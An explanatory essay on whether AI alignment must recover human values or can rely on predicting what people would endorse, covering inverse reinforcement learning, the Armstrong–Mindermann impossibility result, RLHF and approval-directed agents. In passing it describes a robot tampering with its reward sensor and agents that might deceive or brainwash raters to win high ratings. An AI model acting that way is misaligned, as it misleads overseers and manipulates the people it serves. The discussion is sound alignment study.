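# Does AI alignment need to recover human values, or only to predict what people would endorse?

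## What is the difference between recovering values and predicting endorsement?

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want. Nobody has managed to write down in full what people want, so developers mostly have their systems learn it from people's choices and from their judgements of the system's work. A system can learn to predict a person's endorsement, which means forecasting whether they will judge an action or outcome positively. Recovering the person's values requires working out what they care about, which is taken to explain their choices and judgements but can differ from them.

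In many everyday cases, recovering values and predicting endorsement require the same behaviour from an AI. The distinction matters because theorists have proved discouraging results about recovering values, even from perfect data, whereas predicting people's judgements is a familiar statistical problem. If prediction is enough for alignment, those results matter much less.

### A late-night order

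Ruth uses a software assistant to order her groceries, and a month ago she told it that she wants to eat better. At 11:20 p.m. she asks it for potato chips, as she has on most nights since. The assistant could send the chips, offer fruit first, or stop showing snacks after ten o'clock.

To recover Ruth's values, the assistant has to explain why she ordered chips that month despite her remark about eating better. Perhaps she enjoys chips more than she minds what they do to her health, and the remark was a passing resolution. In that case, her orders are good evidence of what she cares about. Or perhaps she cares more about her health and gives in when she is tired, in which case the orders are evidence of a weakness she would like help with. The assistant needs to know which is true, how much she values health relative to pleasure, and how much she minds a machine interfering.

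If its target is endorsement, the assistant needs to predict Ruth's verdict on each thing it could do, such as whether she will be pleased tonight if the chips arrive in twenty minutes, or whether an offer of fruit will annoy her and what she will think of it at breakfast. Her past reactions and those of other customers may be enough to predict this, without deciding whether she is a contented snacker or a tempted dieter. The prediction does depend on whether she gives her verdict on the spot, once she knows the results, or after long reflection. Which of these verdicts should count is a separate problem. The company has a record only of her approval, meaning the endorsement she has actually expressed, for instance with a star rating or by picking one of two suggestions.

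Recovering Ruth's values and predicting what she would endorse are both different from predicting what she will do. The easiest prediction is that she will order chips, but it doesn't establish what she values or what she would endorse.

Her inconsistency is common. Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, ran a free grocery delivery scheme for 389 shoppers in low-income neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles, who did not know they were in an experiment. Each shopper chose a basket from a list of 20 foods a week before delivery. At the door, the delivery person unexpectedly offered up to four swaps, all for foods on the original list. Forty-six per cent of shoppers swapped at least one item, and the final baskets held fewer fruits and vegetables and more calories than the original ones.

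Whether the swaps harmed these shoppers depends on whether we judge by their preferences a week ahead or at the door. The median swapper lost around 5% of the basket's value by the earlier preferences and gained about as much by the later ones. Economists usually treat the later choice as a mistake. Sadoff and colleagues call this habit "simply tradition". They also tried to settle the question with a third measure, which they estimated only from foods that nobody swapped. By that measure, half of the swappers were worse off.

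Asking people in advance helps less than one might hope. In later weeks the researchers let shoppers give up the option of swapping, and 53% did. Those who had swapped before were less likely to give it up (44%) than those who had not (60%). Sadoff and colleagues suspect that people with the most trouble resisting temptation are the least aware of it. The figures could also arise if some swappers were content with their swaps.

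Online platforms face the same difficulty on a larger scale. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares them to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, while the guest hopes the host will take the bowl away. In the paper's model, each item on a platform has some chance of appealing to an impulsive part of the user, which moves on to the next item. Otherwise, a reflective part decides whether to stay. Sessions grow longer when the reflective part finds more that it wants, but also when the impulsive part makes more of the decisions, so a platform that records only session length cannot tell whether a user is happier or more hooked. Kleinberg and colleagues count the reflective part's preferences as the user's real ones, which is a decision about what values are that they make before collecting any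 data.

### The formal terms

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give the problem of recovering values a compact statement. A policy, in their sense, is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation; it has nothing to do with government. A reward function gives every pair of situation and action a numerical score, between −1 and 1 in their set-up, and serves as the formal stand-in for values. The planner is the process, rational or not, that turns a person's reward function into behaviour. With R for the reward function, p for the planner and π for the policy,

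p(R) = π

An observer sees only the policy, π. Ruth's policy of ordering chips at night could come from a reward function that gives chips a higher reward than fruit and a planner that picks the option with the highest reward. It could equally come from a reward function that gives fruit the higher reward and a planner in which temptation overrides reward after ten o'clock.

Regret is the total reward expected from the best available policy minus the total expected from the policy in use, with both scored by the same reward function. Suppose Ruth's values give fruit a score of 0.6 and chips 0.2. An assistant that sends her chips instead of fruit has a regret of 0.4. If the two scores were swapped, the same delivery would have no regret. The size of a mistake therefore depends on the reward function, which is itself in doubt.

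Econometricians have worked on this kind of problem for about a century. They call a quantity identified if unlimited data, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, finds this idea behind more than two dozen variants of the term. Suppose we can only ever observe that x + y = 10. Then the sum is identified but x is not, however many times we observe the sum. This doesn't matter to someone who needs only the sum. If we also assume that neither number is negative, x must lie between 0 and 10. It is then partially identified, meaning that the data and assumptions narrow it to a set of possible values, called the identified set, without picking one. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, surveys thirty years of work that reports such sets and shows how each further assumption changes them. It is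 easy to add an assumption that gives a single answer, such as y = 3, but that assumption may be wrong.

A separate problem arises out of distribution, in situations unlike those the training data came from. More data of the right kind would solve it, but the available data do not cover those situations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives a small example in which an operator can keep or replace an ageing engine. The log of past decisions contains no replacements at high mileage, although replacement is the right choice there, with a long-run value of 4.31. One standard learning method puts that value at 0 and a more cautious one at −2.78, and neither figure is based on any evidence. For Ruth, the equivalent might be the week after she is diagnosed with diabetes.

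### Two ways of learning from people

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds, by trial and error, a policy that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and infers a reward function from it. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem for optimal behaviour. They found that a large set of reward functions fits the same policy, a problem they called degeneracy, and proposed rules of thumb for choosing among them. Many later methods assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually take the better action but slip more often when two actions are close in value. The algorithm tries a reward function, computes the behaviour it would produce, and adjusts the function until the computed behaviour matches what people did.

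The method can work at scale. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) report that the largest published application they know of, in Google Maps, used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

Copying people's behaviour directly would be simpler, but a system that copied Ruth's habits would copy the chips too. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah (2018) points out that imitation can at best match human performance, whereas a system that had learned "what humans care about" could pursue it more capably than people do. In the discussion below the post, Shah adds that to do better than people, the system needs a good model of the mistakes they make.

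Reinforcement learning from human feedback, now the predominant way of aligning large language models, starts from people's judgements. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- or two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which clip they preferred. One neural network learned scores that fit their answers. A second network, the policy, learned to behave in ways that earned high scores, and people then compared clips of its new behaviour. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which nobody had an obvious formula for. With a chatbot, people compare written answers instead of clips.

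The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the scores to the choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is a logistic function of the difference between them:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%, and a lead of three raises it to 95%. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, using the gap between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the scores so that the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Only the differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding 100 to every score changes none of them. Christiano and colleagues set the average to zero.

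Christiano and colleagues note that the score r works as a "preference-predictor" if one views it as a hidden factor that explains the person's judgements. A developer who only wants to forecast approval can treat this factor as a convenient assumption and check the predicted probabilities against new comparisons. But if the developer claims that r measures what people value, they are assuming that the hidden factor is real, and new comparisons of the same sort cannot show whether that is right.

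### Three claims about values and prediction

Arguments about these methods often run together three claims that need separate evidence.

The claim that values cannot be recovered is about what data can determine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even an observer who knows a person's policy perfectly, and so has nothing left to learn by watching, cannot determine the person's reward function. Narrowing it down requires normative assumptions about what counts as the person's values or mistakes, such as siding with the reflective self against the impulsive one. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions.

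To say that an AI need not recover human values is to say that it can act well without doing so. An assistant that does whatever Ruth would approve of, which researchers call an approval-directed agent, predicts her verdicts without a theory of what lies behind them. Econometrics offers some support for this claim. A counterfactual is what would happen, or what someone would say, under conditions that nobody has observed. Rawat and Rust cite results showing that data can settle some counterfactuals, though not others, even when the reward function is only partially identified. Rawat similarly holds that human feedback can produce useful policies although the reward behind them is "partially identified".

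A good predictor might recover values anyway, since perhaps nothing could foresee Ruth's judgements across enough different situations without capturing, in some form, what she cares about. But accuracy in one setting does not show that a predictor has done so. Rawat and Rust give a trivial counterexample in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This reward function fits the person's behaviour perfectly, yet it differs from the true one because it mixes what an action is worth in itself with what the person expects to follow from it. Suppose Ruth orders at twenty past eleven only because the shop closes at half past. The logarithmic reward treats ordering at that hour as valuable in itself, and so implies that she would still order then if the shop stayed open all night, whereas her actual reasons imply that she would wait.

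Someone can consistently believe that values cannot be recovered and that little is lost as a result. Someone who thinks that prediction recovers values has a harder task, because they must answer Armstrong and Mindermann with assumptions or evidence that go beyond behaviour. Both positions give reason to build good predictors, but they lead to different expectations about how those predictors will perform in the week after Ruth's diagnosis. Forecasts based on a grasp of her values should still hold that week, while forecasts based on regularities in her past ratings might not.

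A forecast of what someone would endorse has predictive adequacy if it is accurate enough for a stated use, over a stated range of situations. The use might be choosing Ruth's groceries or planning her medical care. The question is whether alignment needs only predictive adequacy, or whether some uses also require a system to know which of the many values that fit the evidence are the person's own.

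## Can values be recovered from perfectly predicted behaviour?

Behaviour alone cannot reveal a person's values. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this even for an observer who knows exactly how the environment works and knows the person's whole policy, meaning what they would do in every situation, including those that never come up. The observer's only remaining task is to split that policy into a reward function and a planner.

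Paul Christiano, first author on the backflip experiment, described the same difficulty informally in a 2015 essay, *The Easy Goal Inference Problem Is Still Hard*. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The problem is to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". He calls this problem easy because real systems, which see only a small part of the table, face a harder one, but he still considers it "wide open".

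### Any values fit any behaviour

For any policy π and reward function R, the proof defines a planner p that ignores R and always produces π. Then p(R) = π, so R fits the behaviour perfectly. Because this works for every reward function, the policy rules none of them out. Some ambiguity remains even about people who plan perfectly, but Armstrong and Mindermann regard it as harmless or resolvable by watching the person in more environments. Watching more environments does not rule out a planner that ignores rewards, because it can ignore them in every environment.

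The formal definition allows such a planner, though it may look like a cheat. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe three "degenerate" pairs of planner and reward function that fit any policy. Suppose Ruth can order either chips or fruit at 11:20 p.m., and she orders chips.

The indifferent planner orders chips whatever the rewards are, and it is paired with a reward function that is zero everywhere, which implies that Ruth wants nothing. The greedy planner takes the option with the highest immediate reward, and its reward function gives 1 to whatever Ruth does and 0 to everything else. On this account she never chooses wrongly, because she wants chips at night only in the sense that she orders them at night. The anti-greedy planner takes the option with the lowest reward, and its reward function gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, which implies that she always gets the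 worst available result.

Plausible accounts of Ruth can be reversed in the same way. In one account, she scores fruit at 0.6 and chips at 0.2 but gives in to temptation after ten o'clock. A second account flips the sign of both scores and gives her a planner that flips them back before doing what the old planner did. She still orders chips, but her values are now the exact opposite.

| Account of Ruth | Reward for chips | Reward for fruit | How she chooses | What serves her best |
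|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Orders chips regardless | Either |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward | Chips |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward | Fruit |
| Tempted dieter | 0.2 | 0.6 | Gives in after ten o'clock | Fruit |
| Tempted dieter, reversed | −0.2 | −0.6 | Flips the signs, then gives in | Chips |

All five accounts predict an order of chips tonight and on every similar night, but they imply different answers about what the assistant should send. Ten more years of orders would not be evidence for one account over another.

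The ambiguity also arises when people have been manipulated. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they like the products. The advertisements may have overridden what the buyers valued, or the buyers may be fully rational and value a product whenever they have seen it advertised. Both explanations predict the same behaviour with and without the advertisements.

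Armstrong and Mindermann see their result as an instance of the philosopher David Hume's principle that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be without a further assumption. Here the description is of a person's behaviour, and the "ought" is the reward function that an assistant should serve.

### How much a wrong guess can cost

If the assistant cannot tell which reward function is Ruth's, it might look for a policy that does tolerably well under all the candidates. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out with a bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents whose reward signal may be faulty. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, which then registers the maximum reward. The robot could distrust that reading and bake cakes instead,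 but without further information, the reading for cakes could equally be the faulty one.

According to the bound, for any policy an agent follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst regret any policy could have. The proof compares a reward function with its opposite. If M is the highest total reward that any policy could earn under a reward function, and m is the lowest, then a policy that earns G has a regret of M − G. If the sign of every reward is reversed, the same policy has a regret of G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of M − m. The bound follows from choosing the reward function with the widest gap between M and m, because that gap is the worst regret possible.

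In Ruth's case, suppose that one reward function gives chips 1 and fruit −1, and that another gives the reverse. An assistant that always sends the same item risks a regret of 2, whether it sends chips or fruit. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1 under either reward function, which is half of the worst case, and no policy can guarantee less. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a related theorem, in which every policy loses at least half of the attainable value in the worst case if the set of possible reward functions is rich enough.

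The bound is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts reward functions that nobody would take seriously, such as one on which Ruth wants to be poisoned. Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, since they had assumed no connection between the observed reward and the true one. All their positive results also assume that the agent can trust its reward signal in certain places, such as the laboratory, and that the signal is faulty in only a limited number of other places. Someone would have to make a similar assumption about Ruth, for example that she chooses well at breakfast, to rule out most of the table above.

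### Why simple explanations do not help

Computer scientists call results of this kind no-free-lunch theorems, and some apply to ordinary prediction too. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, prove one for programs that assign labels to items. If every possible labelling is equally likely, the labels a program has seen carry no information about the others. A thousand years of blue skies, for example, would leave a green sky tomorrow as likely as a blue one. With two labels, every method is therefore wrong on half of the remaining items on average.

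The usual remedy is Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Lattimore and Hutter measure an object's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A very short program can print a million ones, whereas a record of a million coin tosses would probably need a program about a million bits long. If simple patterns start out more probable than complex ones, a learner can beat chance. They prove only a small advantage in general, but they also describe a method that picks the simplest rule consistent with the examples, which does well when the true rule is simple and the examples are randomly selected. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, add that every scientist relies on some such preference.

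Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity does not single out the right account of Ruth, even though a planner that works by flipping signs looks contrived. Applying a planner to a reward function gives the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. A few extra instructions are enough to turn the policy into a degenerate pair. If the shortest program for Ruth's entire policy ran to a million lines, every pair that fits would need roughly a million lines or more, and the indifferent pair would need only a handful more than a million. Reversing a pair adds little more than two minus signs, so a plausible account of Ruth and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

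These results hold for any programming language that can briefly express basic operations, such as finding the highest number in a list. Somebody could invent a language that expresses the right account of Ruth in a single character, but they would need to know that account first. Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting a program's running time as well as its length leaves the indifferent pair about as simple as before. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be similarly complex excludes the three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

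Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits. They only conjecture that a reasonable pair, meaning one that matches human judgements about what Ruth wants and when she makes a mistake, is more complex. They cannot prove it because nobody has a formal definition of "reasonable", and a definition would probably solve the whole problem.

They support the conjecture by arguing that a reasonable pair has to specify many facts about human error. In one well-known experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify how large this effect is for each person and each product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People's own views on such matters are also unstable. In one study of decision-making, some participants changed their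 minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple theory of human rationality without agreeing on one.

This shows that a reasonable pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the shortest program for the person's behaviour. Perhaps Ruth's brain contains something like a set of wants and a process that acts on them, and the shortest way to generate her behaviour is to simulate both. The degenerate pairs would then contain the reasonable pair plus a few extra instructions. In the standard scheme each extra bit halves a theory's starting probability, so ten extra bits would leave a degenerate pair with about a thousandth of the reasonable pair's starting probability. Simplicity might then favour the reasonable pair, but the margin would depend on details of the programming language,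 which is a weak basis for deciding what a person wants.

Another objection is that the same argument would count against physics. A physicist explains events with laws and starting conditions, and that split has degenerate versions as well. The starting conditions could be an empty void, with a single law that lists everything that ever happens. Nobody concludes from this that physics is impossible. The objection shows that degenerate accounts are no evidence that values are unreal, but the practical difficulty remains, because people use physical theories and accounts of values differently. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that only a theory's predictions matter for making decisions. Two physical theories that agree about every experiment, including those nobody has run, will lead an engineer to the same bridge. The five accounts of Ruth agree about everything she would ever do but still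 lead to different deliveries, because the assistant uses the reward function to decide when to depart from what she would do.

### Assuming a model of people's mistakes

In practice, researchers avoid the impossibility result by assuming a planner, or error model, which Christiano calls "the main affair". Imitation alone would copy Ruth's mistakes, so a system meant to improve on her choices needs the error model to decide which parts of her behaviour to keep. Christiano thinks simple error models are good enough for narrow tasks such as driving, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

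*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how assuming the wrong bias can lead a system to infer the wrong values. A graduate student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student has underestimated the work, as people commonly do. A system that instead attributed the missed deadline to a preference for short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. It could then delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

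A model of human behaviour that is only slightly wrong may still recover values badly. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied the standard models, in which people plan perfectly or with some random noise. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order and 0.5 means that they are nearly unrelated. The standard models assume a discount rate, which sets how much less a person cares about tomorrow's reward than today's. If the assumed rate differs at all from the true one, these models cannot guarantee that the inferred reward function is less than 0.5 from the true one. The same holds for mistakes about how the environment responds to actions.

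A system that is slightly wrong about how much a person discounts future rewards can overlook large rewards or infer ones that are not there. Suppose a reward function includes a bonus of 1,000 today and a penalty of 1,053 tomorrow. For someone who counts tomorrow's rewards at 95% of their value, the two nearly cancel and have little effect on behaviour. For someone who counts them at 96%, they add up to a loss of more than 10, which would outweigh ordinary rewards between −1 and 1.

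Not every mistake matters this much. Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that an observer can be completely wrong about how noisy a person's choices are without misjudging how the person ranks policies. Their negative theorems concern guarantees, so they leave open how large the errors usually are. Ruling out strange reward functions in advance might also avoid some of the problems. Their longer *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still concludes that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be free of error, except perhaps in very narrow settings.

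There is also some evidence that better models of bias help. Chan, Critch and Dragan found in *Human irrationality* (2021) that wrong models of bias led to large errors in inferring rewards, but that the errors shrank as the models improved. Irrationality can even help an observer who knows what form it takes. In one example, a rational person avoids a dangerous hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger, so their behaviour reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the observer which one it is.

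Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead of assuming it. They simulated twelve kinds of agent moving around small grid worlds. Some planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, overconfident or prone to temptation. They trained a neural network to infer both how each agent planned and what rewards it was seeking. They then measured what share of the available reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards.

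When the network started out imitating a perfect planner and adjusted from there, the inferred rewards were good enough to collect 86% of the available reward, averaged over all the agents. Assuming perfect planning throughout gave 67%, and assuming noisy rationality gave 80%. When the network started without assuming the agents were competent, the figure fell to 2.6%. That figure was the same for all twelve agents, which suggests that the inferred rewards had little to do with what any of them wanted.

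Yet that last version was the best at prediction. In new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72% of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 64% for the version that started by assuming competence. It also did better on the short-sighted and overconfident agents. The agents were simulated and the tasks simple, so we can't infer much about people from the exact figures. But the experiment shows that the problem the theorem describes can occur in a real learning system, since the version that predicted best inferred almost worthless values. The inferred values improved when the system assumed that the agents were roughly competent, which is a normative assumption.

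More recent work assumes a more realistic planner. *More Than Irrational* (2025) treats people as reasoning well with limited memory, and *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) treats them as planning with limited attention. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) describes how robots can infer the intention behind a demonstration by assuming that the demonstrator is boundedly rational. These assumptions make each method somewhat less general but allow it to reach an answer.

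In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) instructed language models to play characters with 24 different sets of priorities, so they knew which priorities each character was meant to have. The priorities covered the character's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The characters played three games in which these priorities conflict. From their moves, the researchers estimated priorities and decision errors together. They allowed for a fixed list of errors, such as looking only one step ahead, repeating earlier actions and occasional lapses.

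The estimates broadly matched the instructions, and models fitted to one game helped to predict choices in the others. Where the estimates and instructions differed, it is hard to tell whether the language model departed from its instructions or the method mistook an error for a preference. It is even harder to tell with people, because there are no written instructions to compare with the estimates.

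### Evidence from outside behaviour

Asking people what they want does not get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because answering is also behaviour. Ruth's answers to every possible question are already part of her policy. If she says that she would rather have had fruit, each account in the table can be extended with a planner that makes her say so. To count her words as evidence of what she wants, the assistant has to assume that she is sincere and that she knows her own mind, at least about snacks. Most people would accept these modest assumptions, but they are still normative assumptions, and they can fail, since people misjudge their own biases and answer differently depending on the order of the questions.

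Looking inside the brain is a more promising way to recover values, because the theorem concerns only behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker game. Alice holds a full house that only one unlikely hand can beat, but her opponent, Bob, has been betting very confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants money and thinks, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, thinks from his confidence that he will win, and wants to flatter him by losing. She takes the same action in both cases, but the rewards are exact opposites. If we could read the procedure in her head, we would know whether she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, or from Bob's manner and calls when they are poor.

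Two procedures that produce identical behaviour can therefore be evidence of different values. But we can infer values from a procedure only if we know what its parts represent. A programmer can label a variable "chance of winning", whereas neurons have no labels. Somebody also has to decide which brain processes count as values and which as habits or reflexes. Brain data would narrow the possibilities further than behaviour can, but we would still need normative assumptions.

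The most practical reply starts from the fact that people infer each other's values all the time, and often agree. Hardly anyone who heard about Ruth would suggest that she wants nothing, or that she gets the worst result every time. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share normative assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity, since observation alone, however extensive, could not justify these inferences. A machine could perhaps learn these assumptions. Language models may already have learned many of them from text, which is full of people explaining what others want and where they went wrong.

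*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) applies this knowledge by using a language model to propose what an agent might prefer, predict how the agent would act in each case, and compare those predictions with what the agent does. In the tests, the agents walked towards one of several restaurants, some of which might be closed. A harder test would use agents whose mistakes are as systematic as Ruth's.

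Learning the shared assumptions is also difficult. People's interpretations of each other are themselves behaviour, produced by minds that make mistakes, so we would still have to decide which of these interpretations to trust. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. And people have practised interpreting each other in ordinary situations, so they may agree about Ruth's snacks but might disagree, or be wrong, about choices that no one has faced before.

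A developer can stop the regress by deciding that people's considered interpretations of one another are good enough. That decision is a normative assumption, though a much less arbitrary one than any planner in the table. But a system built on it would be forecasting human judgements about what Ruth wants and when she makes mistakes, rather than discovering her values independently of what anyone thinks about them.

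## Why might predicted endorsement be enough?

If a system is going to forecast human judgements anyway, it could directly forecast whether people would endorse its next action. Christiano proposed this in 2014 in *Approval directed agents*, an essay on Arbital. In his proposal, the agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

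If the agent could answer questions in ordinary language, it could estimate each rating by answering the question "What score from 0 to 1 would the overseer give this action if they understood the situation and had a few hours to think?" Because the overseer rarely has to rate an action in reality, one person can oversee many agents, and the imagined deliberation can last longer than would be practical for a real decision.

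Suppose Ruth is the overseer, and it is 11:20 p.m. again. The assistant predicts that if she thought about it for a few hours, she would be equally likely to rate sending the chips at 0.9 or at 0.3, for an expected rating of 0.6. It expects a rating of 0.7 for offering fruit first and 0.1 for hiding the snacks, so it offers her fruit.

The assistant did not have to decide what Ruth values. Her ratings are part of her policy, so every account that fits the whole policy predicts the same ratings, whether it describes a tempted dieter or her exact opposite. An approval-directed assistant would therefore take the same action under any of these accounts, even if they differ on what would serve her best. The best reason to think that prediction might be enough is that unlimited data about her policy would identify her ratings, even though Armstrong and Mindermann proved that such data could not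 identify her reward function.

### Ratings instead of goals

Christiano also argues that mistakes about approval do less damage than mistakes about goals. If an apathetic overseer rates actions superficially, the agent will work half-heartedly, and somebody will soon notice. A system with a slightly wrong goal has a motive to hide the problem. In another Arbital essay, *Act based agents*, he adds that an agent needs only "the vaguest understanding of humans" to guess that nobody would approve of it killing the user. A roughly correct model of people would lead it to ask them what to do and to avoid manipulating them, and their answers would improve the model. By contrast, Skalse and Abate found that a tiny error about how people discount the future can ruin an inferred reward function. Christiano's argument is informal, though, and he gives examples of harmless errors without proving that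 most errors are harmless.

Even correct predictions can lead to a bad choice if the ratings leave out how much is at stake. Christiano imagines an agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing. The agent believes the overseer knows whether the bridge is safe. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and all others 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so the agent crosses. Christiano proposes penalising a disastrous crossing heavily and needless caution only slightly. If a detour always received 0.999, for instance, the agent would take it.

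Some critics doubt that such an agent differs much from one that pursues a goal, since it still picks whichever action gets the highest score. Rice collects this and other objections in *Possibility of act-based agents*. Byrnes (2026), in *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics*, answers with a distinction he takes from Abram Demski. An agent that tries to bring about high ratings could do so by deceiving or brainwashing the person who gives them, whereas an approval-directed agent evaluates each plan by the overseer's current judgement. Ruth would give a low rating tonight to a plan to brainwash her, even if she would be delighted afterwards.

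That answer assumes that Ruth judges the plans herself. Byrnes points out that a real system might have to evaluate billions of plans, so it would need a learned substitute for her, and its plans might score well only because the substitute is wrong.

### Value inference as a means to approval

Many researchers objected to Christiano's proposal because learning people's goals seems easier than learning which decisions they would approve of. There is plenty of data about what people pursue, but feedback on individual decisions is hard to collect. Christiano replies in *Learn policies or goals?* that an approval-directed agent can use the same data. He asks the reader to imagine trying to earn the approval of an alien overseer. A sensible start would be to watch the aliens, use inverse reinforcement learning to infer what they value, and help them get it. The agent would need only enough ratings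 to confirm a few hypotheses, such as that the overseer approves of actions that lead to outcomes the overseer wants. Most of what it learns about those outcomes could come from ordinary behaviour.

An approval-directed agent can infer values whenever that technique is available, so it should earn approval at least about as well as a system built around the technique. It may do better when the inferred values are wrong. Suppose an assistant infers that Ruth scores fruit at 0.6 and chips at 0.2. If it took these scores as its goal, it might stop showing her snacks after ten o'clock. An approval-directed assistant would treat the scores as an approximation and keep showing her the snacks if it predicted that she would object to the change.

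Christiano also points out that designers already have a standard in mind when they call one method of inferring values better than another. He proposes making that standard explicit and calling a method good if it helps the AI find actions that people approve of. The AI could then improve its own methods of inference, so the designers would not have to find the right one in advance. Christiano was not optimistic that they would find it soon, and he was not sure that a right one exists.

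These arguments assume that success should be measured by approval, which is the point in dispute. If Ruth would approve of something that is bad for her, a system that had inferred her values correctly would serve her better than one that predicted her approval. But its developers would need a way to know that the inference was correct.

### Which claims can be tested

An assistant that predicts Ruth's ratings can find out when it is wrong, for example when it predicts four stars for a delivery and she gives it two. The claim that she values health above pleasure can't be checked this way, because there is no record of her true values to compare it with. A faulty method of extracting values could go unnoticed however much data it used, so its designers would have to get their theory of human error right on the first attempt. Shah and colleagues had programmed the true rewards themselves,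 which is the only reason they could tell that their best predictor had inferred almost worthless ones.

This argument works best for judgements that people give now or could soon give. If the assistant forecasts what Ruth would say after a few hours' thought, the company could occasionally pay her to spend those hours and compare her answer with the forecast. Christiano similarly wants agents in high-stakes settings to consult the real overseer sometimes, even when they can already predict the answer. Nobody can run such a check on what Ruth would conclude after a century of reflection. Even an accurate forecast does not show that the assistant is right to act on it, since the rule for using forecasts may be flawed.

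Someone who believes in true values might reply that scientists learn about many things they cannot look up. For example, thousands of brilliant researchers who studied a cooperative alien species for generations would probably come to understand what the aliens value. But the researchers' evidence of success would be that they could predict what the aliens did and that the aliens endorsed the researchers' account of them.

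### Learning values or defining them

Armstrong, co-author of the impossibility theorem, questions whether there is a true answer to find. In *Learning values, or defining them?*, he compares two uncertain questions. The first is whether a teapot is floating somewhere between the orbits of Earth and Mars, which has a definite answer even though nobody has looked closely enough to be sure of it. The second is who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina, in which the referee allowed a goal that Argentina's Diego Maradona had illegally scored with his hand. Everyone knows the relevant facts about the match, so any remaining disagreement is about what counts as winning.

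Armstrong thinks that many proposals for learning values treat the second kind of question as if it were the first. Their designers write as though a procedure estimates people's true reward function, when they are proposing the procedure as a definition. When a problem arises, designers who believe in a true reward function will try to bring the procedure closer to it, although nobody has defined it satisfactorily. Armstrong would have them ask whether the procedure is a good definition. For example, defining victory by the official result leaves room for fouls that the referee conceals, and whether that is acceptable depends on what the definition is for.

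Predicting endorsement involves both kinds of question. There is presumably a fact about what Ruth would say after a few hours' thought, even if nobody ever checks, as with the teapot. But the decision to let her answer guide the assistant is a matter of definition, and no amount of data could show that it is right. An approval-directed system therefore still depends on a normative assumption about whose rating counts and under what conditions. This assumption is at least easy to see. Ruth can have an opinion about whether a few hours is long enough, but she is unlikely to inspect the model of human error inside an inference algorithm.

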